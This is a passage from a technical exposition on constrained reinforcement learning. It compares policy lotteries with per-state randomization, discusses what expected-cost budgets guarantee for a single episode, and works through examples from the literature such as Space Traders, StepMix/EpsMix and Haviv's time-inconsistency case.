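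A lottery over deterministic policies can draw "always take the risk" with probability 0.1 and "never take it" with probability 0.9. The cost of an episode is then either 100 or 0, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. If the agent instead chooses at random on each visit, with the same probabilities, the mean is still 10 but the standard deviation is only 3.

| Chance that the total cost is | Always-or-never lottery | Fresh draws |
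|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 0.1 | 0.99997 |
| at least 10 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| at least 15 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| at least 21 | 0.1 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

The lottery is less likely than fresh draws to reach any cost threshold up to 14, but more likely to reach any threshold from 15 upward. Someone who can tolerate a cost of 20 but not 100 would prefer fresh draws. Someone for whom one risky action is as bad as a hundred would prefer the lottery, because it avoids the action altogether in nine out of ten episodes.

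If an episode has N visits and the probability of taking the risk is p, the number of risks taken has a standard deviation of N√(p(1 − p)) under the lottery and √(Np(1 − p)) with fresh draws. The lottery's is larger by a factor of √N. With 10,000 visits and p = 0.1, the mean is 1,000 under both methods, but the standard deviation is 3,000 under the lottery and 30 with fresh draws. The difference arises because fresh draws average out within an episode, while the lottery makes only one draw, however long the episode is.

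However, the wide spread comes from mixing "always" with "never", not from drawing the policy in advance. If the agent can count its visits, it can draw a number k from 1 to 10 before the episode and take the risk on visits k, k + 10, k + 20 and so on. Each visit then has a 10% chance of being risky, and every episode costs exactly 10, so the standard deviation is zero. This is also an ex ante lottery over deterministic policies, with the visit number as part of the state.

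### Where a lottery's variance comes from

The cost of an episode under a lottery varies for two reasons. The drawn policy may have a different expected cost from the others, and the environment may add chance of its own while the agent follows it. Let wᵢ be the probability of drawing policy i, let mᵢ and Vᵢ be the mean and variance of the cost under that policy, and let m be the overall mean. Then

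Var(C) = Σᵢ wᵢ Vᵢ + Σᵢ wᵢ (mᵢ − m)²

The first sum is the average variance within the policies, and the second is the variance between them. In the 100-visit example, the number of visits is fixed under each policy, so the first sum is 0. The second is 0.1 × 90² + 0.9 × 10² = 900, which gives a standard deviation of 30 visits.

When a lottery spends a budget b exactly by mixing two policies with expected costs m₁ < b < m₂, the variance between the policies is (b − m₁)(m₂ − b). For slow-slow and fast-fast, this is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Mixing slow-slow equally with fast-slow also earns 0.5 on average, but the variance between the policies is only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Among equally rewarding lotteries, a designer can therefore reduce this part of the variance by mixing policies whose expected costs are close to the budget.

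Threshold probabilities are simpler. The chance that a lottery's cost exceeds k is the weighted average of the chances under its policies:

P(C > k) = Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ(C > k)

The lottery's chance of exceeding k has no extra term for differences between the policies. A designer who knows each policy's chance of exceeding k can therefore limit the lottery's chance with one linear constraint on the weights.

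For a per-state randomized policy, it is more natural to break the cost down by step. With cₜ for the cost at step t, the variance is

Var(C) = Σₜ Var(cₜ) + 2 Σₜ﹤ᵤ Cov(cₜ, cᵤ)

If the step number is part of the state, the occupancy measure determines every term in the first sum but does not determine the covariances. In the 100-visit example, the first sum is 100 × 0.09 = 9 for both methods. The covariances add nothing with fresh draws and 891 with the always-or-never lottery.

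### Space Traders

Researchers who study decision problems with several objectives call these lotteries "mixture policies". Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) use this name in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* and add that random choice is sometimes inappropriate, for example when it means tossing a coin to decide a patient's treatment.

*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) gives an example small enough to work out in full. In Space Traders, a ship carries cargo from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. For each leg it can take a slow, safe indirect path, a direct path where pirates may intercept it, or a teleporter that takes no time but fails more often.

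| Leg and path | Chance of success | Time if it succeeds | Time if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward, indirect | 1 | 12 | – |
| Outward, direct | 0.9 | 6 | 1 |
| Outward, teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Return, indirect | 1 | 10 | – |
| Return, direct | 0.9 | 8 | 7 |
| Return, teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The aim is to minimize the average time while keeping the mission's probability of success at 0.88 or higher. The best of the nine deterministic policies is to go out by the direct path and return by the indirect one. This policy succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes 14.5 time units on average.

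A lottery does better on both counts. The agent always returns by the indirect path, but goes out by teleporter with probability 0.65 and by the indirect path with probability 0.35. Vamplew and colleagues report a success rate of 90.25% and an average time of 13.225. Lowering the probability of going out by the indirect path to 0.2 would reduce the success rate to exactly 88% and the average time to 11.2.

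The transition probabilities also give the outcomes of single missions.

| Outcome of one mission | Direct out, indirect back | 0.65/0.35 lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds after 10 time units | 0 | 0.5525 |
| Succeeds after 16 time units | 0.9 | 0 |
| Succeeds after 22 time units | 0 | 0.35 |
| Fails | 0.1 | 0.0975 |
| Standard deviation of the time | 4.5 | 7.1 |

The deterministic policy is more predictable. The lottery's variance is 49.7, of which about 41.5 comes from the difference between the two drawn policies and 8.3 from the teleporter's failures. If the customer needs the payment within 16 time units, the deterministic policy succeeds 90% of the time and the lottery 55%. If the deadline is 12, the deterministic policy always misses it, while the lottery meets it 55% of the time.

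Vamplew and colleagues caution that policies that vary this widely may not suit every application, and that people may prefer the more consistent outcomes of a deterministic policy for many problems. In Space Traders, this caution applies equally to per-state randomization. The two policies in the lottery differ only in what the ship does at A, and the ship makes that choice once. Drawing a policy before departure therefore gives each run the same probability as drawing an action at A.

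Even the best deterministic policy is hard to find by choosing actions one state at a time. In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. It settled on this policy in only 1 of 20 trials. With a learning rate that fell over time, all 20 trials ended with "indirect out, direct back", which has the same success rate of 0.9 but takes 19.9 time units. At B, the direct path succeeds with probability 0.9, which is high enough on its own, so the algorithm chooses it because it is faster. The ship must then take the safe, slow path out. The algorithm does not take into account that a safer return would allow a riskier start.

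When Ding and colleagues gave the algorithm running estimates of the average return over all episodes, including those that never reach B, it found the best deterministic policy in all 20 trials.

### The utility of an average and the average utility

The Space Traders target applies to an average over many missions. A single mission either succeeds or fails, so it has no success rate. Researchers therefore distinguish two objectives, both of which use a utility function to "scalarize" returns, or turn several numbers into one. The scalarized expected return averages the returns over episodes and then applies the utility function to the average. The expected scalarized return applies the utility function to each episode's return and then averages the results.

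Ding and colleagues use commuting as an example of the first objective, because a commuter who wants a short journey on average can accept an occasional bad day. Their example of the second is medical treatment, because each patient cares about their own outcome, not the average over patients. If we scored each Space Traders mission separately and allowed no failures, the only acceptable choice would be the safe path in both directions, which always succeeds but takes 22 time units.

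The two objectives agree if the utility function is linear, since the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, but otherwise they can rank policies very differently. Roijers and colleagues describe a problem with one state and three actions, whose reward pairs are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the utility is the smaller of the two total returns, so both returns must be high for a good result.

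| Way of acting | Average return | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the third action | (10, 10) | 10 | 10 |
| Lottery: always the first or always the second | (15, 15) | 15 | 0 |
| Fresh coin toss between them at each step | (15, 15) | 15 | about 12.2 |
| Alternate between them, starting with the first | (15.8, 14.2) | 14.2 | 14.2 |

In this example, drawing one policy per episode and randomizing at every state have the same occupancy measure, so their average returns are equal. But with one policy per episode, each episode returns 30 on one objective and 0 on the other, so its utility is always zero. Randomizing at every state comes close to balancing the objectives within each episode, and alternating comes closer still without any randomness.

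This also affects how to read claims that randomization makes outcomes fairer. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, treat each objective as the interest of a different user and argue that stochastic policies can be fairer than deterministic ones. Their welfare function gives the most weight to the worst-off user, but it takes expected returns as input. A lottery that gives everything to one of two users with equal probability is perfectly fair by that measure, although every run leaves the other user with nothing. The paper also proposes policies that track the rewards so far, which can correct an imbalance during the run.

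### Recording the cost so far

The two-junction task shows that the occupancy measure does not determine the chance of exceeding a threshold. It does if we make the accumulated cost part of the state. The second junction then becomes two states, one for a vehicle that has incurred no cost so far and one for a vehicle that has incurred a cost of 1. The table gives the occupancy measure of the enlarged problem at these two states.

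| State and action at junction 2 | All-or-none lottery | At-most-one lottery | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| cost so far 0, fast | 0 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| cost so far 0, slow | 3/4 | 1/2 | 9/16 |
| cost so far 1, fast | 1/4 | 0 | 1/16 |
| cost so far 1, slow | 0 | 1/4 | 3/16 |

The three methods now have different occupancy measures, and the chance of cost 2 is simply the entry for "cost so far 1, fast". In general, let d(s, z, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s with accumulated cost z. If every episode ends with one visit to a final state called "end", where the only action is to stop, then

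P(C > k) = Σ d(end, z, stop), summed over all z above k

The chance of exceeding k is linear in the enlarged occupancy measure, so limiting it adds one linear constraint to the program. A designer can require an expected cost of at most 0.5 and also rule out a cost of 2. For the vehicle, the at-most-one lottery satisfies both constraints and still earns the maximum of 0.5.

The mean of C² is linear in the same way if we weight each final entry by z². The variance is nonlinear because it also contains the square of the expected cost. But if we fix the expected cost in advance, that square is a constant, and a limit on the variance is linear too.

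The enlarged state also removes much of the difference between the two forms of randomization. Applying the earlier lottery-to-policy conversion to the enlarged problem preserves the enlarged occupancy measure and therefore the whole distribution of the final cost. Under the policy converted from the at-most-one lottery, the vehicle goes fast at the first junction with probability 1/4. At the second, it goes slow if the cost so far is 1 and otherwise goes fast with probability 1/3. The vehicle draws afresh at each junction, but its total cost never reaches 2.

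If the only aim is to minimize the chance of exceeding k, the enlarged problem is an ordinary unconstrained one, so some deterministic policy is optimal. Its actions may depend on the cost so far. Roijers and colleagues use an example with rewards to show why this dependence helps. An agent has already collected either (5, 0) or (3, 3) and must choose between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). Utility is again the smaller total. After (5, 0) the agent should take (0, 5), for totals of (5, 5). After (3, 3) it should take (4, 4), for totals of (7, 7). An agent that ignores what it has collected must make the same choice in both cases, so it does worse in one of them.

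Tracking the accumulated cost requires a larger table. In the 100-visit example, the accumulated cost takes 101 values. For a single threshold k, the agent can stop counting once it has passed k, so k + 2 values are enough when costs are whole numbers. Costs that are not round numbers can produce up to 2ⁿ different totals over n decisions, so in practice the designer has to round them. With discounting, the agent can instead track the remaining allowance by subtracting each cost and dividing the result by γ, but the allowance can take a great many values.

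### Scoring one run or infinitely many

Besides accumulated cost, an objective can depend on the whole pattern of state visits in a run. For example, it can measure how evenly an agent explores or how closely it imitates an expert. *Convex* reinforcement learning covers objectives of this kind, which apply a nonlinear function F to how often the agent visits each state.

The usual method applies F to the expected frequencies. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, call this the infinite-trials objective, because the observed frequencies match the expected ones only after infinitely many episodes. Their finite-trials objective applies F to the frequencies observed in n episodes and then takes the average. They give the example of an investor who can run a trading strategy only once, and so cares about the result of that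 run rather than the average over many runs.

In the 100-visit example, suppose we want the agent to take the risky action on 10% of visits, and the penalty is the squared distance between 0.1 and the share of visits on which it actually does. Under the infinite-trials objective, the always-or-never lottery and fresh draws both have a penalty of 0. On a single trial, the average penalty is 0.09 for the lottery and 0.0009 for fresh draws, a hundredth as much.

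Mutti and colleagues prove a limit on how much an agent can lose by optimizing the infinite-trials objective when people will score it on n episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

4LT √(2S log(4T/δ) / n)

Here T is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states, and L caps how fast F can change as the frequencies change. Halving the limit takes four times as many episodes. The limit is also very loose for small n. Two sets of frequencies can differ by at most 2 in total, so the loss can never exceed 2L, but with 10 steps, 5 states and δ = 0.05, the formula only drops below 2L after about 27,000 episodes.

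Their experiments are better evidence that the loss is real. In three small tasks, they compared the best policy for a single trial with the best policy for infinitely many, over 1,000 runs:

- In an exploration task with 6 steps, the single-trial policy visited the states equally often in every run. The infinite-trials policy randomized in all three states, and some of its runs were uneven.
- In an investment task with 5 steps, the agent chose between safe and risky assets, and the objective depended on its worst outcomes. The single-trial policy adjusted its choices to what had already happened and did significantly better.
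- In an imitation task with 12 steps, an expert had divided its time between two states in the proportions 1/3 and 2/3. The single-trial policy matched these proportions exactly, and the infinite-trials policy sometimes missed them.

Mutti and colleagues note that in the exploration and investment tasks, the best single-trial policy was deterministic but depended on the history of the run. The reason is the same as for accumulated cost. If the state records the entire history, F becomes an ordinary reward that the agent receives at the end, and an unconstrained problem with ordinary rewards has a deterministic solution.

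Expected-cost budgets are not affected. In their list of objectives, Mutti and colleagues mark ordinary rewards and linear constraints as the cases where one trial and infinitely many are equivalent. But their proof applies the constraint to the expected frequencies, so it does not cover a rule that every run must satisfy.

They also suggested that the difference fades when episodes go on forever, but Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) show in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* that with discounting it generally doesn't. In their counterexample, the agent chooses between two states at the first step and then stays in the chosen state forever. It tries to minimize the sum of the squared visit frequencies, which is low when it spreads its time evenly. If the agent chooses by flipping a fair coin and the discount factor is 0.9, the sum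 is 0.415 for the expected frequencies but 0.82 for any single run, because each run spends all its remaining time in one state.

That agent randomizes at every state, but it behaves like an always-or-never lottery because the environment makes its first choice permanent. Per-state draws average out within an episode only if the agent can draw again.

Santos and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the gap. If F curves upward at least as strongly as a constant c requires, then the average score over K episodes exceeds the infinite-trials score by at least

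(c / 2K) Σₛ Σₐ Var[d̂(s, a)]

where d̂(s, a) is the discounted frequency of a pair in one run. The gap thus depends on how much the frequencies vary from run to run, which is exactly what the occupancy measure leaves open. They state the result for per-state policies, but the proof only requires the runs to be independent, so it also holds for a lottery that the agent draws anew before each episode. In the 100-visit example, the lottery needs 100 times as many episodes as fresh draws to bring the average penalty down to the same level.

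Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, optimize the single-trial objective directly by adding to the state a running discounted count of each state-action pair. They prove that deterministic policies that use these counts are again sufficient. Policies that depend only on the current state can be strictly worse than policies that also depend on the time, and those can be strictly worse than policies that depend on the history.

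Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to exactly k. The agent goes through the list, includes or skips each number, and receives a penalty equal to the squared distance between its total and k. When the numbers are small, this is easy to solve by keeping track of the total. It becomes hard when there are too many possible totals to list, which also limits the method of recording the cost so far.

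Santos and colleagues' method searches ahead from the agent's current situation at each step, simulating 4,000 continuations, so it doesn't have to list every possibility. It scored better than the best infinite-trials policy in eight of nine test settings and tied in the other. In FrozenLake, a grid of slippery ice where the aim was to explore evenly, its average penalty was 0.40, compared with 0.48 for the infinite-trials policy and 0.51 for random actions. On a small imitation task, the penalty fell from 0.02 to 0.002. The method needs a simulator of the environment, and its record of past visits becomes unwieldy when there are many states and actions.

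## What an expected-cost budget promises about one episode

An expected-cost budget limits an average, so it leaves a wide range of outcomes open to a single run. It does limit how often very costly runs can happen. If the cost C is never negative and its average is at most b, then for any k above 0

P(C ≥ k) ≤ b / k

By Markov's inequality, if the expected cost is at most b, the probability that an episode costs k or more is at most b/k. This holds because such episodes contribute at least k × P(C ≥ k) to the average. In the two-junction task, where b = 0.5, the chance of a cost of 2 is therefore at most 1/4. The all-or-none lottery reaches this limit by drawing fast-fast with probability 1/4, so the budget alone cannot guarantee a smaller chance.

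People who set a budget often want more than this. The problem is partly that "the agent meets the budget" can mean several things.

### Four readings of the budget

- Before any draw, the average cost over all sources of chance is at most b. This is the expected-cost budget as we have used it so far.
- Given the drawn policy, the average cost is at most b, whichever policy the lottery selects.
- From the current state onward, the cost so far plus the expected cost of the rest of the episode is at most b, in every state where the agent has to act.
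- In every run, the realized cost is at most b.

The table applies these readings to three ways of going fast a quarter of the time at each junction. Each entry is the highest possible value, which can be compared with the budget of 0.5.

| Reading | All-or-none lottery | At-most-one lottery | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost before any draw | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected cost given the drawn policy | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
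| Expected total on arrival at junction 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Realized cost | 2 | 1 | 2 |

All three methods meet the budget in expectation before any draw, but none meets it in every run. Separate draws also pass the per-policy test, though only because the vehicle selects no policy before it sets off. If it tossed both coins in advance, each possible run would be as likely as before, but the vehicle would start with a drawn policy. With probability 1/16, that policy would be fast-fast, which has an expected cost of 2. The result of the per-policy test therefore depends on when the agent makes its draws, even if its behavior on the road is the same.

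### When the excess becomes known

If a vehicle draws separately at each junction and goes fast at the first, its expected total cost is then 1.25, because it has already incurred a cost of 1 and has a 1/4 chance of incurring another. The next table shows how the expected total cost changes during the episode, with the probability of each value in brackets.

| Moment | All-or-none lottery | Separate draws |
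|---|---|---|
| Before any draw | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the lottery's draw | 2 (1/4) or 0 (3/4) | 0.5, since there is no lottery |
| After the first junction | 2 (1/4) or 0 (3/4) | 1.25 (1/4) or 0.25 (3/4) |
| After the second junction | 2 (1/4) or 0 (3/4) | 2 (1/16), 1 (6/16) or 0 (9/16) |

Both methods exceed 0.5 in some runs. Anyone who sees the lottery draw knows about the excess before the vehicle moves, whereas with separate draws it becomes clear one junction at a time.

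Learning the draw early doesn't let an operator avoid the over-budget policy, fast-fast, and keep the reward. If the operator rejects fast-fast whenever it is drawn, the vehicle runs slow-slow in every episode and the expected reward drops from 0.5 to 0, because all of the lottery's reward comes from fast-fast.

Every entry in the table averages to 0.5. This is true in general, because the average of the updated expectations over everything the agent might learn equals the original expectation. If a plan uses the whole budget b and what the agent learns lowers the expected total below b in some runs, it must raise the total above b in others. A plan that uses the whole budget can therefore always stay within it later only if nothing the agent learns changes the expected total. With a budget of 1, fast-slow is such a plan, because it costs exactly 1 every time.

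### Holding every drawn policy to the budget

If the designer requires every policy in the support to have an expected cost of at most b, the lottery's expected reward cannot exceed that of the best policy in the support.

The proof is the same as for an unconstrained problem, restricted to policies that meet the budget. Let R* be the highest expected reward of any deterministic policy that meets the budget. No policy in the support has an expected reward above R*, so the weighted average of their expected rewards cannot exceed R*.

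Any lottery that beats R* must therefore sometimes draw a policy that exceeds the budget. In the two-junction task, a lottery between fast-fast and slow-slow does so a quarter of the time. In Rawat's engine example, the lottery that earns 4.67 draws "always replace" with probability about 0.65. Under that policy, replacements make up about 31% of all decisions, after discounting, against a budget of 20%. So in about two out of three episodes the owner follows a policy that would exceed the budget on its own, and in the rest follows "never replace", which keeps the average within budget. An owner who never used a policy that exceeds the budget would earn at most 3.45.

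### Holding every run to the budget

McMahan and Zhu (2023) study a stricter requirement in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*: the accumulated cost must stay within the budget at every point in every run. They give the example of a car's fuel tank. Having enough fuel on average is not sufficient, because the car must reach each filling station before the tank runs dry. Refueling counts as a negative cost, so the total at the end of the trip could be within budget even if the car had run out of fuel on the way. When costs are never negative, the running total is highest at the end, so the requirement is the same as a limit on the realized cost.

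Randomizing also has no advantage when an episode has finitely many possible histories and the policy must stay within the budget in every run.

1. Let the agent make all its draws in advance, one for each history in which it might have to act. As with the product lottery, this gives a lottery over deterministic policies that produces the same runs with the same probabilities. The actions of these policies may depend on the history.
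2. The lottery's chance of breaking the budget is the weighted average of its policies' chances. The average is zero, and no chance is negative, so every policy in the support has a zero chance of breaking the budget.
3. The lottery's expected reward is also a weighted average, so at least one policy in the support earns as much as the lottery does. That policy is deterministic and stays within the budget in every run.

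McMahan and Zhu prove the same result without a lottery. Wherever the policy randomizes, they keep only the action with the highest expected reward. Every run of the new policy is one the old policy could have produced, so no run can exceed the budget. This step would fail with an expected-cost budget, because the discarded actions may be the low-cost ones that keep the average down. If the vehicle with separate draws always kept its more rewarding action, it would go fast at both junctions and incur a cost of 2.

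The proof also fails if the designer lets the realized cost exceed the budget in a small share of runs, say at most 5%. A lottery can then include a policy that always exceeds the budget, as long as it draws such a policy in no more than 5% of runs. The limit again applies to an average over runs, so randomizing can be worthwhile.

The deterministic policy may need to remember what it has spent. Suppose a task has one state, two steps and a budget of 1. The first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second, the agent can take a safe action with no cost or reward, or a risky one with a cost of 1 and a reward of 100. An agent that remembers the first cost takes the risky action exactly when that cost was 0 and earns 50 on average, while one that doesn't remember must always take the safe action and earns nothing. Raising the reward of 100 widens the gap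 without limit, consistent with McMahan and Zhu's result that policies without this memory can be arbitrarily bad even in tasks of this size.

Their method again makes the accumulated cost part of the state, but it lists only the states and totals that the agent can reach without taking an action that could immediately exceed the budget. This leaves an ordinary problem without a budget, which standard algorithms can solve, but the list can become very long. Even with one state and fixed costs, the budgeted problem is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items to pack under a weight limit, so it is NP-hard. With two or more budgets, it is NP-hard even to find a policy that meets them all. McMahan and Zhu also give faster algorithms that let the agent exceed the budget by a small, chosen amount.

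The achievable reward is also more sensitive to the exact limit when the limit applies to every run. With a limit of 1, the vehicle can go fast once and earn 1. With a limit of 0.99, it can never go fast and earns 0, whereas an expected-cost budget of 0.99 would still allow an average reward of 0.99.

A very low expected-cost budget does not give the protection of a strict limit. With a budget of 0.1, the vehicle can still use a lottery that draws fast-fast with probability 0.05. Fast-fast runs are rarer than before, but each still has a cost of 2.

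### Checking the budget along the way

A limit that applies from the current state onward is stricter than a limit on the overall average but weaker than a guarantee for every run. In the two-junction task, one optimal policy meets this limit: the vehicle always goes slow at the first junction and tosses a fair coin at the second. When it reaches the second junction, its cost so far is 0 and its expected remaining cost is 0.5, which is just within the budget. If the coin comes up "fast", the cost is 1, but the vehicle has no further decision to make. Tossing the coin at the first junction instead gives the same averages but violates the limit, because half of the vehicles arrive at the second junction with a cost of 1.

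A deterministic policy can fail the test too. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe a rover that must cross a cave with an expected-cost budget of 5. Rocky ground damages its wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel A is more rewarding than tunnel B but may be rocky, and the rover's sensor is right only 80% of the time. In a simplified version, the rover approaches tunnel A and takes a reading. The expected cost of going through A is 8 after a bad reading and 2 after a good one. Both readings are equally likely, so going through A regardless has an expected cost of 5 and meets the budget. This plan is optimal, earning 12 compared with 10 for choosing B at the outset.

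In half of all runs, the rover gets a bad reading and drives on at an expected cost of 8, even though tunnel B would keep it within the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". The rover's policy is deterministic, so banning randomization would not prevent it. Replanning after the reading does not solve the problem either. A rover that reapplies the limit of 5 will turn back to tunnel B after a bad reading, and its average reward will be lower than if it had chosen B from the start.

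Ho and colleagues instead require the cost so far plus the expected remaining cost to stay within the budget after every possible history. They prove that if at least one policy meets this requirement, then some deterministic policy is optimal. The history includes the latest action, so each action that a randomized policy might draw must meet the requirement. The designer can therefore keep one of the best of these actions and drop the others. The coin toss at the second junction would not meet the requirement, because the vehicle exceeds the budget as soon as it draws "fast".

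If the agent can see its state and each action has a fixed cost there, this requirement is equivalent to a limit on the realized cost of every run. By the end of the episode no future cost remains, so the test compares the actual total with the budget. The two requirements differ for the rover because it cannot be sure where the rocks are, so a run can pass every test and still damage the wheels.

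Requiring a policy to meet the safety constraint at every state can reduce its reward. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) gives a two-step example in which a safety score must average at least 1/2. The agent has two possible first actions. One always leads to a state with a score of 1 and no reward. The other leads with equal probability to a state where the agent can get a score and a reward of 1, or to a state where both are 0. The second action averages 1/2 for both score and reward, so it meets the requirement when measured from the start. But if every later state must reach a score of 1/2 on its own, the agent has to take the first action to avoid the state with a score of 0, and its reward falls to 0.

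### StepMix and EpsMix

Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, compare the two forms of randomization directly. Their agent starts with a baseline policy known to be acceptable and has to learn a better one without performing much worse along the way. In every episode, its expected total reward must stay above a floor, which is equivalent to an expected-cost budget. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step's cost is 1 minus its reward, a floor of 2.2 over three steps becomes a budget of 0.8.

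They define two ways to combine policies π¹ and π² with a weight ρ between 0 and 1:

- A step mixture averages the action probabilities. At each step, it takes action a in state s with probability ρπ¹(a | s) + (1 − ρ)π²(a | s).
- An episodic mixture picks π¹ with probability ρ and π² with probability 1 − ρ at the start of the episode, and follows the chosen policy to the end.

An episodic mixture is an ex ante lottery, except that its two policies may themselves randomize. Its expected reward is the weighted average of the two policies' expected rewards. A step mixture's expected reward can be quite different from that average, as in the two-route example. If the vehicle earns 1 for going fast through junction x, an equal episodic mixture of policies A and B has an expected reward of 0.45, but an equal step mixture has an expected reward of 0.25. If the expected reward must be at least 0.4,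 a designer who averaged the two policies' expected rewards would wrongly conclude that the step mixture meets the requirement.

The StepMix algorithm avoids this error by mixing only policies that differ at a single step. In each episode, it uses the data so far to compute an optimistic policy, the one that would be best if the uncertain estimates turned out favorably. It then forms a sequence of candidate policies, where candidate h follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy after that. Neighboring candidates therefore differ at only one step.

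Averaging the action probabilities of two neighbors, which differ at only one step, also averages their occupancy measures. The two policies behave identically before that step, so they reach each state at that step with the same probability. The mixture averages their action probabilities there, and because the two policies choose actions the same way in every state afterwards, the averages carry through to the end. Expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so it averages too.

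StepMix computes a cautious lower estimate of each candidate's expected reward and finds the candidate with the fewest baseline steps whose estimate clears the floor. If that is the fully optimistic policy, the agent follows it. Otherwise the agent mixes this candidate with its riskier neighbor, giving the neighbor a weight of

ρ = (L_safe − floor) / (L_safe − L_risky)

where L_safe and L_risky are the two lower estimates. This weight brings the mixture's lower estimate down exactly to the floor. If no candidate clears the floor, the agent follows the baseline.

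EpsMix uses the same formula but needs no chain. It draws either the baseline or the optimistic policy for each episode, so the expected value is always the weighted average of the two policies' values. If the lower estimates are 2.4 for the baseline and 1.6 for the optimistic policy, and the floor is 2.2, the agent draws the optimistic policy with probability (2.4 − 2.2) / (2.4 − 1.6) = 1/4.

Both algorithms have the same guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ, the expected reward stays above the floor in every episode of training. The δ allows for misleading data, and the expectation averages over everything that can happen within an episode, including the draw between policies. The algorithms also learn almost as fast as they would without a floor. Their regret, the total expected reward they lose by not playing the best policy from the start, grows in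 proportion to √K, where K is the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. The floor adds a term that grows only logarithmically with K but is large when the baseline is barely above the floor.

Li and colleagues point out that EpsMix is less conservative than StepMix in one respect, because the policy it selects for an episode may have an expected reward below the floor. EpsMix meets the floor on average over the random choice of policy. In the example with estimates of 2.4 and 1.6, the selected policy could fall below the floor in a quarter of episodes.

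The contrast between StepMix and EpsMix is partly a matter of timing. The neighboring policies in StepMix differ at only one step, which occurs once per episode, so choosing between them before the episode would give every run the same probability as randomizing at that step. An agent that chose early would sometimes select the riskier neighbor, whose lower estimate is below the floor. So StepMix also relies on a policy that may fall below the floor on its own. The main difference is that StepMix mixes two similar policies, while EpsMix may mix two very different ones.

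Li and colleagues tested both algorithms on a randomly generated task with 5 states, 5 actions and 3 steps, and averaged the results over 10 trials. Both converged to the optimal policy, though EpsMix did so slightly faster, and they report no violations for either. BPI-UCBVI, which does not take the floor into account, fell below it in early episodes.

The paper does not define what counts as a violation. Its curves show the expected return of each episode, so a violation probably means an expected return below the floor. It is unlikely to mean a single run with a reward below the floor, because transitions are random and a policy whose average is just above the floor will usually have some runs below it. For EpsMix, it also matters whether the expectation is taken before or after the policy is drawn. Zero violations would confirm the theorem if the expectation is taken before the draw,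 but would be a stronger result than the theorem guarantees if it is taken after.

Li and colleagues argue that a guarantee for each episode is more practical than one for the whole of training, and give the example of a robot that must not damage itself while learning to walk. Under their guarantee, the robot can't use good episodes to offset bad ones later. But the guarantee limits only the expected damage in each episode, so any particular episode can still end in a fall.

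### Haviv's example

The rover's plan was optimal when it set out but looked wrong after a bad reading. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) gives the opposite example, in which the budget makes the agent too cautious after good news.

The process starts by moving to region 1 or state y with equal probability. Region 1 has no reward and a risk of 0.2. At y, the agent chooses between action a, which leads to region 2, and action b, which leads to region 3. Haviv measures risk as the long-run share of time the process spends in bad states, but the arithmetic is the same if we treat it as the probability of an accident in one episode. The expected risk from the start must not exceed 0.125.

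```
          1/2
  start ------> region 1          risk 0.2    reward 0
    |
    | 1/2
    v       a
    y --------> region 2          risk 0.05   reward 10
    |       b
    +---------> region 3          risk 0.1    reward 20
```

Seen from the start, the two choices have these expected risks:

- a: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125
- b: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15

Action a just meets the limit. Action b and any mixture of a and b exceed it, so the only acceptable plan is to take a. But an agent that started at y with the same limit would take b, because b's risk of 0.1 is below 0.125 and its reward is twice as high.

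This violates Bellman's principle of optimality, which states that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from any state the plan reaches. Backward induction relies on this principle. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) uses a related term, calling a policy time consistent if, at every stage and given the history so far, the remaining policy is optimal. Haviv's agent gives up a reward of 10 at y because of the danger in region 1, even though it already knows it has escaped that danger.

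### Should the limit move?

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reply that the plan is still optimal at y if we adjust the limit there. Region 1 accounts for 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the allowance of 0.125. The remaining 0.025 is for runs that reach y, which happens half of the time, so the limit at y is 0.025 / 0.5 = 0.05. Only action a meets it. In general, if the plan reaches a state with probability p, and the average risk in all other runs is m, the adjusted limit in that state is

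(b − (1 − p)m) / p

Chong and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a form of Bellman's principle still holds: a plan that is optimal from the start is also optimal in every state it reaches, if the limit in that state is set to this adjusted value.

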